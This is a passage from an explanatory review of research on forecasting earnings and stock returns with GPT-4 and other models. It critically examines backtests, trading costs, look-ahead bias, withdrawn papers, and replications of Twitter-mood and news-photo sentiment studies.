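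The year-by-year figures in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with this tie, because they show GPT-4 ahead of the network in all 54 years, by 0.9 points on average. If both sets of figures describe the same network and the same companies, GPT-4 must also be ahead in the total.

Kim and colleagues then turned each of GPT-4's written analyses into an embedding and trained another network to forecast earnings from that alone. It was right 59.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.7% without the passages on ratios and to 57.1% without those on trends, but only to 58.9% without the closing paragraph of reasons. So the paragraph that a fund manager would most likely read as the explanation added almost nothing to the forecast. A network that received both the analysis and the original figures did best, at 63.2%.

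The researchers conclude that GPT-4's forecasts rest on the insights in its text, partly because its forecasts had a 94% correlation with those of the text-based network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an analysis that ends in "earnings are likely to rise" already states the forecast, and the network needed only to detect this.

### A portfolio held for a year

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could make money. Companies in the sample had published their accounts by the end of March. The researchers waited until 30 June to give investors time to absorb the accounts, then held a long-short portfolio for a year. They bought shares for which GPT-4 forecast a moderate or large rise in earnings and shorted those for which it forecast a moderate or large fall. They limited each side to a tenth of the sample, choosing the companies for which GPT-4 had assigned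 the highest probabilities to the words it wrote.

With equal weights, the GPT-4 portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.36, compared with 2.54 for the specially trained network. With stocks weighted by company size, the ratios were 1.47 for GPT-4 and 1.79 for the network. Trading costs of 10 bp reduced GPT-4's ratios to 2.84 and 0.95, respectively. Its alpha, adjusted for five common factors and momentum, was 84 bp a month with equal weights and 37 bp with weights by size.

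The equal-weighted result is suspiciously good. Before the stricter factor adjustments, the portfolio had an alpha of more than 12% a year. A return of 12% to 15% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.36 implies a volatility of about 4%, roughly a quarter of the stock market's, for a strategy that picks shares once a year from accounts already public for three months. Much of the return came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and borrow. The size-weighted Sharpe ratio after costs, 0.95, is closer to what a large fund might have expected, provided the forecasts contain no hindsight.

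### Another team finds a coin toss

Li, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar task in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2023), which they have revised several times since. Their sample was 7,114 quarterly earnings releases by 1,000 randomly chosen companies, from the year before and the year after April 2023, the training cutoff of the version they used. They gave GPT-4 the text of each release and ten financial statements, and asked it in plain language to pick out the three most informative sentences, calculate the three most relevant financial measures, and forecast earnings per share for the coming year.

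The direction implied by GPT-4's forecasts was right 49.3% of the time. When Li and colleagues asked it for the direction outright, it was right 47.7% of the time. Analysts were right 71.1% of the time. Li and colleagues report that they tried to replicate Kim and colleagues' finding but could not support it. They attribute this to differences in the sample, the period and the wording of the task, and to possible look-ahead bias in the earlier study.

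This test used simpler prompts than the original experiment and supplied the text of the earnings release along with the accounts. Kim and colleagues had got only 52.3% with their own simple prompt, so the like-for-like gap may be about five points rather than thirteen. Li and colleagues also tried an elaborate prompt modelled on the curriculum for financial analysts, but for that prompt they reported the pattern of GPT-4's errors, not how often it got the direction right.

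The analysts' accuracy differs between the two studies by 18 points, more than GPT-4's does. The period studied doesn't explain the gap, because when Kim and colleagues tested earnings for 2023, which fall in the period Li and colleagues studied, their analysts were right only 53.1% of the time. Timing doesn't explain it either, since forecasts made four to six months later were right only 56.7% of the time. Li and colleagues used analysts' forecasts of earnings under official accounting rules, while Kim and colleagues used forecasts of "street" earnings, which leave out one-off items, but scored them against the official figure. As a check, Kim and colleagues dropped the cases where the two measures moved in opposite directions, and the analysts were still right only 53.2% of the time. Until someone accounts for the gap, the claim that GPT-4 beats analysts depends heavily on which study's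 analysts it is compared with.

Li and colleagues focused more on when GPT-4 can be trusted. Its average error was 7.6% of the share price, but the median was only 2.5%, so a minority of very bad forecasts raised the average considerably. GPT-4 was more accurate than the analysts in more than a quarter of cases. Its forecasts were better when it chose the same financial measures that analysts forecast for that company, and worse when it picked out gloomy sentences. The researchers combined such signs into a score from 0 to 7. The average error was 13% of the share price at the bottom of the scale and 3% at the top.

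This score is less useful to investors than the figures suggest. Part of it requires knowing which measures analysts forecast, so it is of little use for companies that no analyst covers. Large companies with many analysts are also easier to forecast in general, and once Li and colleagues controlled for size and coverage, the benefit from matching the analysts' measures shrank by about two thirds. GPT-4's own confidence score is also a poor warning of error, because its stated confidence did not fall when its errors grew after the training cutoff.

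### Two withdrawn papers

Nikolaev withdrew the paper on financial statements from arXiv in February 2025. The November 2024 draft is still available there, with a note that a newer version has been withdrawn but no explanation. Kim et al. (2024) had reported the same accuracy figures in an October 2024 brief, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, for SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists. SUERF has temporarily taken down the brief at the author's request and expects to repost it once it has been revised. An undated page at the university's business school still presents the finding that GPT-4 outperforms the median analyst as current.

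The same three researchers withdrew a different paper in October 2025, and this time they explained why. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained share-price reactions better than the originals did. A co-author independently tried to reproduce the key results using the paper's method and could not. No one has publicly given this as the reason for withdrawing the paper on company accounts.

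### Can a language model do the sums?

Bradford Levy (2025), who works at the same business school, argues in *Caution Ahead* that much of AI models' apparent superiority in accounting and finance comes from artefacts of the models and has no economic basis. He blames poor numerical reasoning and look-ahead bias.

An LLM splits text into short pieces, so it may handle 48,215 as "482" followed by "15", and it predicts the digits of an answer much as it predicts words. It can therefore write down the right formula for a profit margin and still get the result wrong. Levy tested LLMs on numerical tasks from accounting and finance and concluded that they perform poorly and that people should use them with care. If he is right about the models of that time, it is odd that GPT-4, using figures alone, could match a network built for the task, and something else may have helped it.

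Li and colleagues disagree in part. They found that GPT-4's handling of numbers varied widely. It was more likely to choose the measures that analysts emphasise when a company's accounts were detailed and internally consistent, and when the company was large and well covered. This criticism has become outdated faster than the one about memory, since newer models are much better at mathematics and can run code for calculations. OpenAI now sells a version of ChatGPT for bankers and equity researchers that includes companies' financial statements. 杨 (2026), in *研究员要失业了？*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that users can trace its figures and conclusions to the original sources. That makes errors easier to catch, but a user who checks every figure still doesn't know whether the forecast is any good.

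### Could GPT-4 have recognised the companies?

GPT-4 might have memorized companies' later results, as Llama 2 might have in the news backtests. Kim and colleagues used anonymous accounts to prevent that, and tested in several ways whether this worked.

In one test, GPT-4 had to name the ten most likely companies behind each of 10,000 sets of accounts and guess the year. It named the right company 0.07% of the time, less often than random guessing would. It kept naming the same famous companies, such as Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time, against 3.3% by chance, and nearly always guessed 2019, 2020 or 2021. The accuracy of its forecasts also fell sharply in 1974, 2008, 2009 and 2020, when a model that had recognised the year could have used its knowledge of the coming slump.

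These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was recalling answers, but they don't fully rule out subtler help from its training data. A model that can't name a company might still associate certain patterns of figures with later success. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) proposed a stricter test, based on events that nobody could have predicted from the information given. If a model reads an earnings call from 2019 and lists a pandemic among the company's risks, it must have drawn on later text. They found such leaks when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies, and they warn that prompt instructions are a limited remedy.

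The clearest test of whether GPT-4 was remembering earnings rather than forecasting them uses results published after its training data ended. Kim and colleagues had it forecast 2023 earnings from companies' 2022 accounts. GPT-4 was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the specially trained network and 53.1% for analysts. OpenAI later described a version of the model as trained on data up to December 2023, by which time most companies had reported three quarters of that year. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a version whose training data ended in April 2023 and got similar results. This is their best evidence that GPT-4 was not relying on memory, but it covers a single year, in which the same economy affected every company.

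Text is harder to anonymise than accounts, because a description of products or a chief executive's turn of phrase can identify a company without its name. In 2023, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin tested the effect of removing company names from news headlines, which GPT-3.5 rated as good or bad for a stock. In the period covered by the model's training, they expected a trading strategy based on the ratings to do worse without the names, since the model could no longer recall what happened next, but it did better. They suggest that a name distracts the model, because its general impression of the company affects how it rates the news. The effect was strongest for large companies, about which the model had presumably seen the most text. The result is a net effect, so memory may still have helped the strategy with names, but by less than distraction harmed it.

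Masking can also remove legitimate information, which is the concern of *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025). If the pump maker announces that its largest customer has cancelled an order, the customer's name shows an analyst whether the problem is limited to one buyer or affects a whole industry. Hiding the name protects a backtest from hindsight, but the model then interprets the announcement less well than it would in use. The accounts that Kim and colleagues used had lost context in the same way. A 3% margin is ordinary for a supermarket but alarming for a software company, and the accounts did not state outright which kind of company GPT-4 was analysing.

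Masking the accounts does not remove one kind of hindsight, which Li and colleagues call a "time-traveler's advantage". A model trained in the 2020s has learned from decades of later research on how to analyse accounts, so when GPT-4 judged a balance sheet from 1970, it could apply methods that no analyst had at the time, including Ou and Penman's 1989 work on which ratios predict earnings. The specially trained network's weights were free of this hindsight because it learned only from the preceding five years, but its 59 variables came from the same 1989 study.

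## ChatGPT rates news headlines

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 one headline at a time and checked each rating against the share price over the next day or two. In the October 2025 version of the paper, a portfolio built on these ratings would have gained from the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but nobody could have traded in time to earn that gain. The ratings also predict a much smaller move afterwards, which an investor might be able to trade on, but trading costs would take much of the profit. The strategy's Sharpe ratio also fell every year.

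### One headline, three possible answers

Lopez-Lira and Tang prompt GPT-4 to act as a financial expert who recommends stocks, and give it a company's name and one headline. GPT-4 must answer YES if the headline is good for the share price in the short term, NO if it is bad and UNKNOWN if it is uncertain, and add a sentence of explanation. The researchers convert the answers into scores of 1, −1 and 0. The average score was 0.31, so GPT-4 rated more headlines good than bad.

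One headline from December 2023 reported that the health insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. The data vendor's software gave the headline a positive score of 0.65 for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

GPT-4 writes its explanation after the rating, so the explanation cannot have shaped the rating. The order seems to matter little for headlines, since GPT-4 gave the same rating for 93.5% of 1,000 headlines when Lopez-Lira and Tang had it reason first. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, got nearly all of GPT-4's advantage from making it work through the accounts step by step, presumably because accounts leave more to work out than a headline does.

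The sample has 159,137 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 companies listed on the main American exchanges. The start date was chosen to avoid look-ahead bias, because the training data of this version of GPT-4 stops in September 2021. About 82% of the headlines came out before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m., and the main results use these.

### The reaction nobody can trade on

Each day, Lopez-Lira and Tang formed a long-short portfolio that bought equal amounts of every stock with a positive score and sold short equal amounts of every stock with a negative one. On average, it held about 70 stocks long and 20 short each day. They then divided each price move into the initial reaction before the market opened and the drift afterward.

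The portfolio gained an average of 3.06% a day on the initial market reaction and made money on 93% of days. For news released during trading hours, it made money on 89% of days, but that measure runs from the previous close to 15 minutes after the release, so it includes any move before the headline appeared. An investor would have had to hold the positions before the news came out to earn these returns, so they show only that GPT-4 tends to interpret headlines as the market does.

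GPT-4's 90% figure is the share of days on which the portfolio made money, not the share of headlines it rated correctly. Gains on some of the 90 stocks can outweigh losses on others, so the portfolio can make money despite many mistakes. If all the stocks moved by the same amount and independently of one another, a model that rated only 60% of headlines correctly would still make money on about 95% of days. Real moves vary in size and are partly related, so this is only an illustration of how a modest edge per headline can produce such a high figure.

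### The drift that follows

Between the opening and the close of the same day, the portfolio earned an average of 34 bp before costs. It made money on 58% of days and had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. It earned another 19 bp the day after and nothing reliable from then on. Of the 34 bp, 26 came from the short side. The size of the company mattered even more, as this split of the sample into thirds shows:

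| Company size | Drift after good news | Drift after bad news | Sharpe ratio of the long-short portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | +0.06% | −0.70% | 3.09 |
| Middle third | +0.11% | −0.18% | 2.09 |
| Largest third | +0.05% | +0.06% | 0.06 |

There was essentially no profit in trading the largest companies, whose share prices rose slightly after bad news. This pattern fits Shleifer and Vishny's limits to arbitrage, which are tightest for small companies.

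Lopez-Lira and Tang also sorted the headlines by subject, using embeddings to group similar ones. The table gives the average move in the direction of GPT-4's rating, in basis points.

| Subject | Headlines | Initial reaction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades by company insiders | 16,790 | 71 | 26 |
| Dividends | 6,930 | 46 | 22 |
| Healthcare conferences | 3,066 | 104 | 34 |
| Earnings and revenue | 11,440 | 337 | −5 |
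| Clinical trials | 6,357 | 309 | −11 |

Prices adjusted immediately to earnings and trial results, for which the negative drift figures do not differ reliably from zero, and more slowly to routine notices. The average drift across all subjects was only 9 basis points per headline. The portfolio earned more because it gained on both good-news and bad-news stocks and held positions of equal total value in its 70 good-news stocks and its 20 bad-news stocks.

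GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labeled the groups, and one label looks wrong. The group it called strategic partnerships, which also had no drift, seems to be mostly notices that a company will present at a Goldman Sachs conference. So the paper's finding that markets absorb partnership news immediately is doubtful.

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices drift because few investors can reason well enough about the news. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 14 bp of drift on insider trades, which can be hard to interpret, and the two models did equally well on dividend notices, which hardly anyone struggles to understand. But the strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio on simply worded headlines (2.32) than on complex ones (1.47). Inattention explains these results better than difficulty does.

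### Do larger models do better?

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same test with 11 other models and concluded that the ability to forecast from headlines emerges as models grow. Their appendix repeats the comparison with and without small companies, defined as those below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange. These are the Sharpe ratios before costs:

| Model | All companies | Small companies only | Without small companies |
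|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.97 | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| DistilBART | 1.26 | 0.32 | 2.95 |
| BART-Large | 1.05 | 0.22 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2, largest version | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| FinBERT | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| GPT-1 | −0.64 | −1.12 | 0.07 |

The first column supports their conclusion. In the last column, BART-Large, a 2019 model with about 400 million adjustable numbers, and DistilBART, a trimmed version of it, both did better than GPT-4. Lopez-Lira and Tang estimate that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion adjustable numbers, which OpenAI has not confirmed. They write that the ranking is very similar for small and larger companies, with GPT-4 at the top, but this does not match their figures. GPT-4's clear advantage was in small companies, where its short side held an average of only three stocks a day.

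The models in the comparison also differ in more than size. The older models cannot follow instructions, so the researchers had GPT-1 complete a sentence about the share price and BART sort headlines into three categories. FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, rated three quarters of the headlines neutral, which left few stocks to trade. A classifier trained on embeddings, a method related to the one Kelly and colleagues used, reached 2.53.

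### What costs do to 34 basis points

News about a company rarely lasts more than a day, so the strategy replaces almost its entire portfolio daily. For each dollar of capital it buys about a dollar of shares and sells short about another, which gives a turnover of roughly 190% a day. The daily return after costs is then:

net return = gross return − turnover × cost of a round trip

A round trip is a purchase and a sale of the same shares. At 10 bp, the return falls from 34 bp to 34 − 1.9 × 10 = 15 bp, and at about 18 bp it disappears. Lopez-Lira and Tang's cost tests give these results, with daily returns in basis points:

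| Cost of a round trip | Daily return, equal amounts | Sharpe ratio | Daily return, weighted by company size | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | 33.6 | 2.97 | 5.4 | 0.56 |
| 5 bp | 24.1 | 2.13 | −3.9 | −0.40 |
| 10 bp | 14.6 | 1.29 | −13.1 | −1.36 |
| 20 bp | −4.5 | −0.39 | −31.7 | −3.27 |

With holdings weighted by company size, a cost of 3 bp is enough to remove the profit. The researchers assume that trades take place in the opening and closing auctions, where everyone trades at a single price. This avoids the gap between buying and selling prices, but a large order still moves the auction price. Zhang and Zhang's figures for smaller companies, a median of about 10 bp and a mean of 20 bp, fall on either side of the break-even point, even if they cover a whole round trip.

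Trading less doesn't help much. Lopez-Lira and Tang tried moving only a quarter of the way to each day's target portfolio, which cut turnover to 46%. But this also cut the amount invested by almost three quarters, so profits and costs fell together. At a trading cost of 10 bp, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.34. Leaving out small companies probably works better. That portfolio earned 25 bp a day before costs, and if its turnover matched the full strategy's, a cost of 10 bp per round trip would leave about 6 bp.

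The strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can handle, is also limited. On a quarter of the company-days in the sample, investors traded fewer than about 220,000 shares. At an assumed price of $5 a share, that is $1.1 million a day. A fund that keeps its orders below a tenth of the daily volume could sell $110,000 of such a stock. If it shorted equal amounts of 20 stocks, and the least traded of them set the limit, its short positions would total $2.2 million. At 14.6 bp a day, the fund would make about $800,000 a year, which would suit a small trading firm but not a large asset manager.

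### Did wider use of language models erode the signal?

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of LLMs and offer a mathematical model of how it could happen. In the model, attentive investors understand most of a news item at once, while inattentive ones understand part of it at first and the rest later. Other people trade for unrelated reasons and make prices unpredictable, which keeps the attentive investors from correcting the price fully.

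Suppose the pump maker's shares cost €50 when bad news comes out. Attentive investors now value a share at €47. Inattentive investors absorb half of the news and value it at €48.50. The price is an average of the two values, weighted by how many people hold each view and how confidently they trade on it. If attentive investors have 60% of the weight, the price is 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 48.50 = €47.60, and it drifts to €47 as the others catch up.

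A language model that values the share at €47.20 signals a sale at €47.60, and the sale makes money. A weaker model that values it at €48.20 signals a purchase, which loses money. The theory therefore includes a minimum quality below which a language model is useless for trading, even if it gets much right. If every inattentive investor starts to use the better model and the weights stay the same, the price goes straight to 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 47.20 = €47.08. The drift then shrinks from 60 cents to 8, which removes most of the profit from trading on the signal.

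The theory also predicts more drift in small stocks and after bad news, where fewer attentive investors find it worth trading. But Lopez-Lira and Tang developed it to account for results they already had, so its fit with those results gives it little support. They have no data on which investors used an LLM, and they call the evidence on efficiency suggestive.

One rival explanation is chance. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly the square root of 252 divided by the number of trading days, so short periods give very imprecise figures:

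| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

The ratio probably fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. A straight line through the four figures slopes down by about 1.8 a year, and if nothing had really changed, a slope that steep would turn up about one time in 30. Without the 64 days of 2021, the chance is closer to one in six. A constant ratio of 3 also fits inside all four ranges.

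Adoption of language models does not easily explain the timing of the fall. More than half of it happened between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022 and that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. Professional traders could also have used BART since 2019, and for larger companies it would have worked as well as GPT-4.

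Interest rates also rose quickly in 2022 and the shares of many small, unprofitable companies collapsed, which may have made prices drift further than usual after bad news. Common factors such as company size and the market's overall direction explain only about 1 of the 34 bp, so the strategy was not simply a bet on falling small stocks. But the 34 bp is an average over the whole period, so drift may still have been unusually strong at the start.

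A leak of later text into the training data could also produce a declining Sharpe ratio. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the training data contained a small amount of text from after September 2021. If that text covered late 2021 better than 2024, the model's advantage would fade over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue against a leak by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's lead in predicting drift grew from about zero in 2021 to 8.9 bp in 2023, then narrowed to 3.7 bp in 2024, whereas a leak should have made it shrink from the start. This is reasonable evidence, but the comparison would not detect a leak that both models shared.

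### Tests on later news

Kemal Kirtac's results suggest that investors could still profit from later news, which would be unlikely if LLMs had closed the gap. In an earlier paper, *Sentiment trading with large language models* (2024), Kirtac and Germano scored news with several language models, bought the top fifth of stocks and sold short the bottom fifth. They deducted 10 bp in costs for each trade. The strategy using the best model, Meta's OPT, reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.05 between August 2021 and July 2023. Meta released OPT in May 2022, so no investor could have used it for the first nine months of that period.

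Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, fixed that problem by testing only on news published after every model in the comparison had been released. The strongest model was a version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Kirtac trained it on about 702,000 news stories from 2010 to 2023, each labelled by whether the share beat or lagged the market over three days, and tested it on 190,236 stories from June 2024 to January 2026. Stories published before 9:30 a.m. could lead to a trade the same day, while later ones could lead to a trade only on the next trading day. Stocks in the portfolio were weighted by company size, each purchase or sale cost 5 basis points, and trades were limited to a tenth of a stock's daily volume.

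The model got the direction right 78.7% of the time, against 50.3% for the Loughran-McDonald word list, and the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.85 after costs. In a hand-sorted sample of 1,200 articles, the model gained most over the word list on sentences with a contrast, such as higher revenue but lower margins. It was right on 80% of these, compared with 44% for the word list.

These results are hard to reconcile with Lopez-Lira and Tang's, whose size-weighted portfolio lost money with trading costs half as high. The difference most likely comes from when Kirtac starts counting the return. The paper uses daily returns from CRSP, the standard database of American share prices, and those normally run from one close to the next. It doesn't mention opening prices. If a 7:30 a.m. story gets credit for the whole day's return, the result includes the price jump at the opening. Nobody could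 trade on that initial reaction, which was worth 3.06% a day on paper to Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio. Kirtac describes a stricter test that delays every signal by a day, but gives no figures for it.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent with each other. An average gain of 0.34% a day over roughly 417 trading days should compound to about 280%, but the paper reports 180%. The word-list portfolio gained an average of 0.08% a day, which at its volatility should have produced a total gain of about 30%, but the paper reports a 9% loss. Kirtac reports that the ranking of the models holds at costs of up to 50 bp, but this does not mean that any of them still makes money.

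Kirtac also ran the procedure on free news and price data for companies in the S&P 500 index. The model was right 61% of the time and the Sharpe ratio was 0.92, which is much closer to what others have found. Kirtac attributes the difference from the earlier result to less precise timestamps and errors in matching stories to companies, but the restriction to large companies may matter as much.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports another backtest on large companies, covering 2018 to 2025. Before trading costs, a rule-based strategy had a significant alpha. With a charge of 5 bp per trade, the combined strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 with no weight on the sentiment signal, 0.11 with half weight and 0.16 with full weight. The signal lowered the ratio at either weight, presumably because the extra trades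 cost more than they earned.

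## Measuring investor mood from social media, photographs and front pages

A sentiment model rests on the claim that investors' mood temporarily pushes prices away from value, whereas the systems described so far estimate what a text implies about a company's value. If mood does affect prices this way, a measure of it should predict a price move and then its reversal. Researchers have tried to measure mood from tweets, news photographs, front-page headlines and posts on investor platforms. The best-known measures, from Twitter and from photographs, did not hold up well when other researchers checked them. Newer measures from investor platforms look stronger but cover few years.

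### Telling mood from information

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann set out the standard theory of how investor mood affects prices in 1990. Some investors trade on beliefs that the facts do not support, and when they are too optimistic they bid prices up. Better-informed investors bet against them, but only cautiously, because the optimism may grow before it fades, and the bet would lose money until then. Prices therefore overshoot, and later returns are low.

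Suppose the pump maker's shares cost €50 when a day of gloomy press coverage pushes them down to €49. What happens next depends on what the coverage contained:

| Coverage | Before | Next day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloom without news | €50 | €49 | €50 |
| Bad news, understood at once | €50 | €49 | €49 |
| Bad news, understood slowly | €50 | €49 | €48.50 |

The first day looks the same in all three cases, so the test is whether the price comes back, as it mostly did after the pessimistic newspaper columns that Tetlock studied. Researchers usually run the test as a regression of each day's market return on the pessimism P of the five days before:

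return today = b1 × P(1 day ago) + b2 × P(2 days ago) + … + b5 × P(5 days ago) + other variables

If P measures mood, b1 should be negative, b2 to b5 should add up to a positive number, and all five should add up to about zero.

A price reversal can also result from a change in risk. When investors learn that the economy has become riskier, they demand a higher return for holding shares, so prices drop and then rise faster than usual. This pattern is normally slower than a reversal caused by mood. Researchers therefore look for other signs of mood. It should have more effect on small and volatile stocks, as Baker and Wurgler found, and it should raise trading volume, because people who share the mood trade with people who do not.

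### Twitter mood and the Dow

Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, analysed 9.9 million tweets that about 2.7 million people posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept tweets with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me" and dropped those with links. They then measured mood with two tools. One counted positive and negative words. The other, which they built from a psychological questionnaire, scored six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. The questionnaire has only 72 words, too few for short tweets, so they expanded the list to 964 terms that often occur near those words on the web.

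They first checked whether adding recent mood to recent changes in the Dow Jones index improved a linear forecast of the next change. This is a Granger causality test, which despite its name detects only predictive information. Calm passed the usual 5% threshold when the forecast used two to five days of mood data. The other five moods and the positive-negative score did not. But if seven independent measures were pure noise and each was tested once, at least one would pass about 30% of the time.

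Bollen and colleagues then trained a self-organising fuzzy neural network, which learns soft rules such as "if the Dow was fairly high yesterday and calm was low, expect a fall" and adds rules as needed. Its inputs were the Dow's last three closing values, either alone or with three days of mood data. They trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December.

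| Mood inputs | Days right out of 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 73.3% |
| Positive-negative score | 11 | 73.3% |
| Calm | 13 | 86.7% |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7% |

The abstract gives the best accuracy as 87.6%, and the press repeated that figure. No number of correct days out of 15 gives 87.6%, so it is presumably a misprint for 86.7%, which is 13 out of 15.

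Bollen and colleagues compared their network's 13 correct days out of 15 with coin tossing, which would do as well or better about 0.4% of the time. A fairer comparison is with the same network without mood data, which got 11 days right, or 73.3%. If that were its true accuracy, it would get 13 or more days right about one time in five. Calm, the input that raised the score to 13, was the best of seven mood inputs tried on the same 15 days. The researchers had also picked a period when the Dow had steadied after a volatile autumn and nothing unusual was happening.

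### The fund and the failed replication

Derwent Capital Markets, a family-owned hedge fund, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and raised tens of millions of dollars to trade on the idea. The fund closed within a year, according to *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017). The owners then tried to sell the mood indicators to day traders, and auctioned the business for about £120,000 after advertising a guide price of £5 million.

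Funds close for many reasons, but the claimed accuracy was hard to reconcile with any failure. Under the break-even formula, a trader who is right 86.7% of the time on daily moves of 1% gains 0.73% a day on average before costs, enough to multiply the money more than sixfold in a year. Pav's simulation produced a Sharpe ratio above 8.

Lachanski and Pav bought from Twitter the surviving tweets from 2007 and 2008 that matched the original study's search phrases. This gave them about 90% of the original data, plus earlier months. They did not have the program that scored the moods, and they write that the original researchers gave no meaningful response to their requests since 2012. So they built their own scores from lists of calm and anxious words and focused on the score whose chart looked most like the published chart.

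On the original dates, this score was weakly linked to the Dow, and one of five versions of the test was significant at the 5% level. With the months from July 2007 added, which Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation, no version was significant even at the 10% level. The next test was to forecast the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December 2008. With the longer training period, adding mood raised the number of days forecast correctly from 24 to 25 in a linear model and lowered it from 27 to 23 in a more flexible one.

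They also examined a step that several earlier critics had questioned. To put the moods on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues had compared each day's mood with the average of the days before and after it, so each score contained later information. Bollen's team did not use this scaling for the neural network, but left unclear whether they had used it for the linear test. If mood merely reacts to the market on the same day, a market jump tomorrow improves tomorrow's mood, which raises the average and lowers today's score. Today's low score then seems to predict tomorrow's jump. When the average covers four days on each side, the false correlation can reach about −0.11.

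This flaw probably does not explain the result, since Bollen and colleagues reported that calm came before rises, not falls. Lachanski and Pav's own score did not reproduce the result either. Their main explanation is that the many possible moods, word weights, time lags and start dates gave the original researchers plenty of chances to find a pattern in noise. They could not test this directly without the original program. They were also sceptics from the start, calling themselves "spiritual followers" of Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient-market hypothesis.

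The Twitter result did not resemble the mood effects found in earlier studies, which moved prices within about a day. Calm had no effect on the Dow the next day but a lasting one after that. Bollen and colleagues did not test whether the Dow's gains later reversed.

### A network that scores news photographs

Obaid and Pukthuanthong (2022), in *A picture is worth a thousand words*, applied the idea behind Tetlock's study of a newspaper column to pictures. They used Inception V3, a convolutional neural network that Google had trained to recognise objects in more than a million photographs. Such a network passes small filters over an image. The early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to shapes such as faces and objects. They then trained Inception V3 further on 1,269 images that people had labelled by sentiment, the same kind of transfer learning that Kraus and Feuerriegel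 used for company announcements.

They ran the network on photographs from *Wall Street Journal* articles published between August 2008 and September 2020. It scored each photograph between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as negative. Their measure, Photo Pessimism, is the share of each day's photographs that were negative. It averaged 22.8% with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, so a day with 12 negative photographs out of 40 was about one standard deviation above average.

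The results closely matched the mood theory. A one-standard-deviation increase in Photo Pessimism was associated with a market return 5.2 basis points lower the next day and 11.2 basis points higher in total over the following four days. The overall effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Photo Pessimism also predicted trading volume, and its link with returns was strongest in periods of fear and among stocks that are hard to arbitrage.

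Lan, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of Obaid and Pukthuanthong's photo pessimism result*, reproduced these returns from data Obaid and Pukthuanthong had made public. The next-day fall remained statistically significant when they left out any single year except 2011. It also lost significance when they removed just 20 of the 3,044 days, all of them in 2011. For any other year, they could remove the 100 most influential days and the fall was still significant. Nineteen of the 20 days were between 25 August and 28 December 2011, when news photographs showed the Arab Spring uprisings. The S&P 500 index rose by about 8% over those months.

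Almost any result weakens when the days that support it most are deleted, so Lan and colleagues simulated how much weakening to expect. They generated some datasets in which the photo effect was real and others in which it was a fluke, then deleted the 20 most influential days of a single year from each. The effect shrank as much as it had in the actual data in at most 1% of the simulations where it was real, and in 29% of those where it was a fluke.

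Lan and colleagues found the next-day fall in only two single years, 2011 and the last months of 2008. It did not appear in the pandemic year of 2020, which weakens one possible defence of the theory. A defender could argue that mood matters most in frightening times, since late 2011 followed a steep market fall over the Greek debt crisis, but the effect should then have appeared in 2020 too. A second set of photographs, from the agency Getty Images and covering 2008 to 2018, showed no link with the next day's return. When Lan and colleagues ran the same network on the newspaper's daily photo selections, they found that its labels often did not make sense.

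### ChatGPT rates the front page

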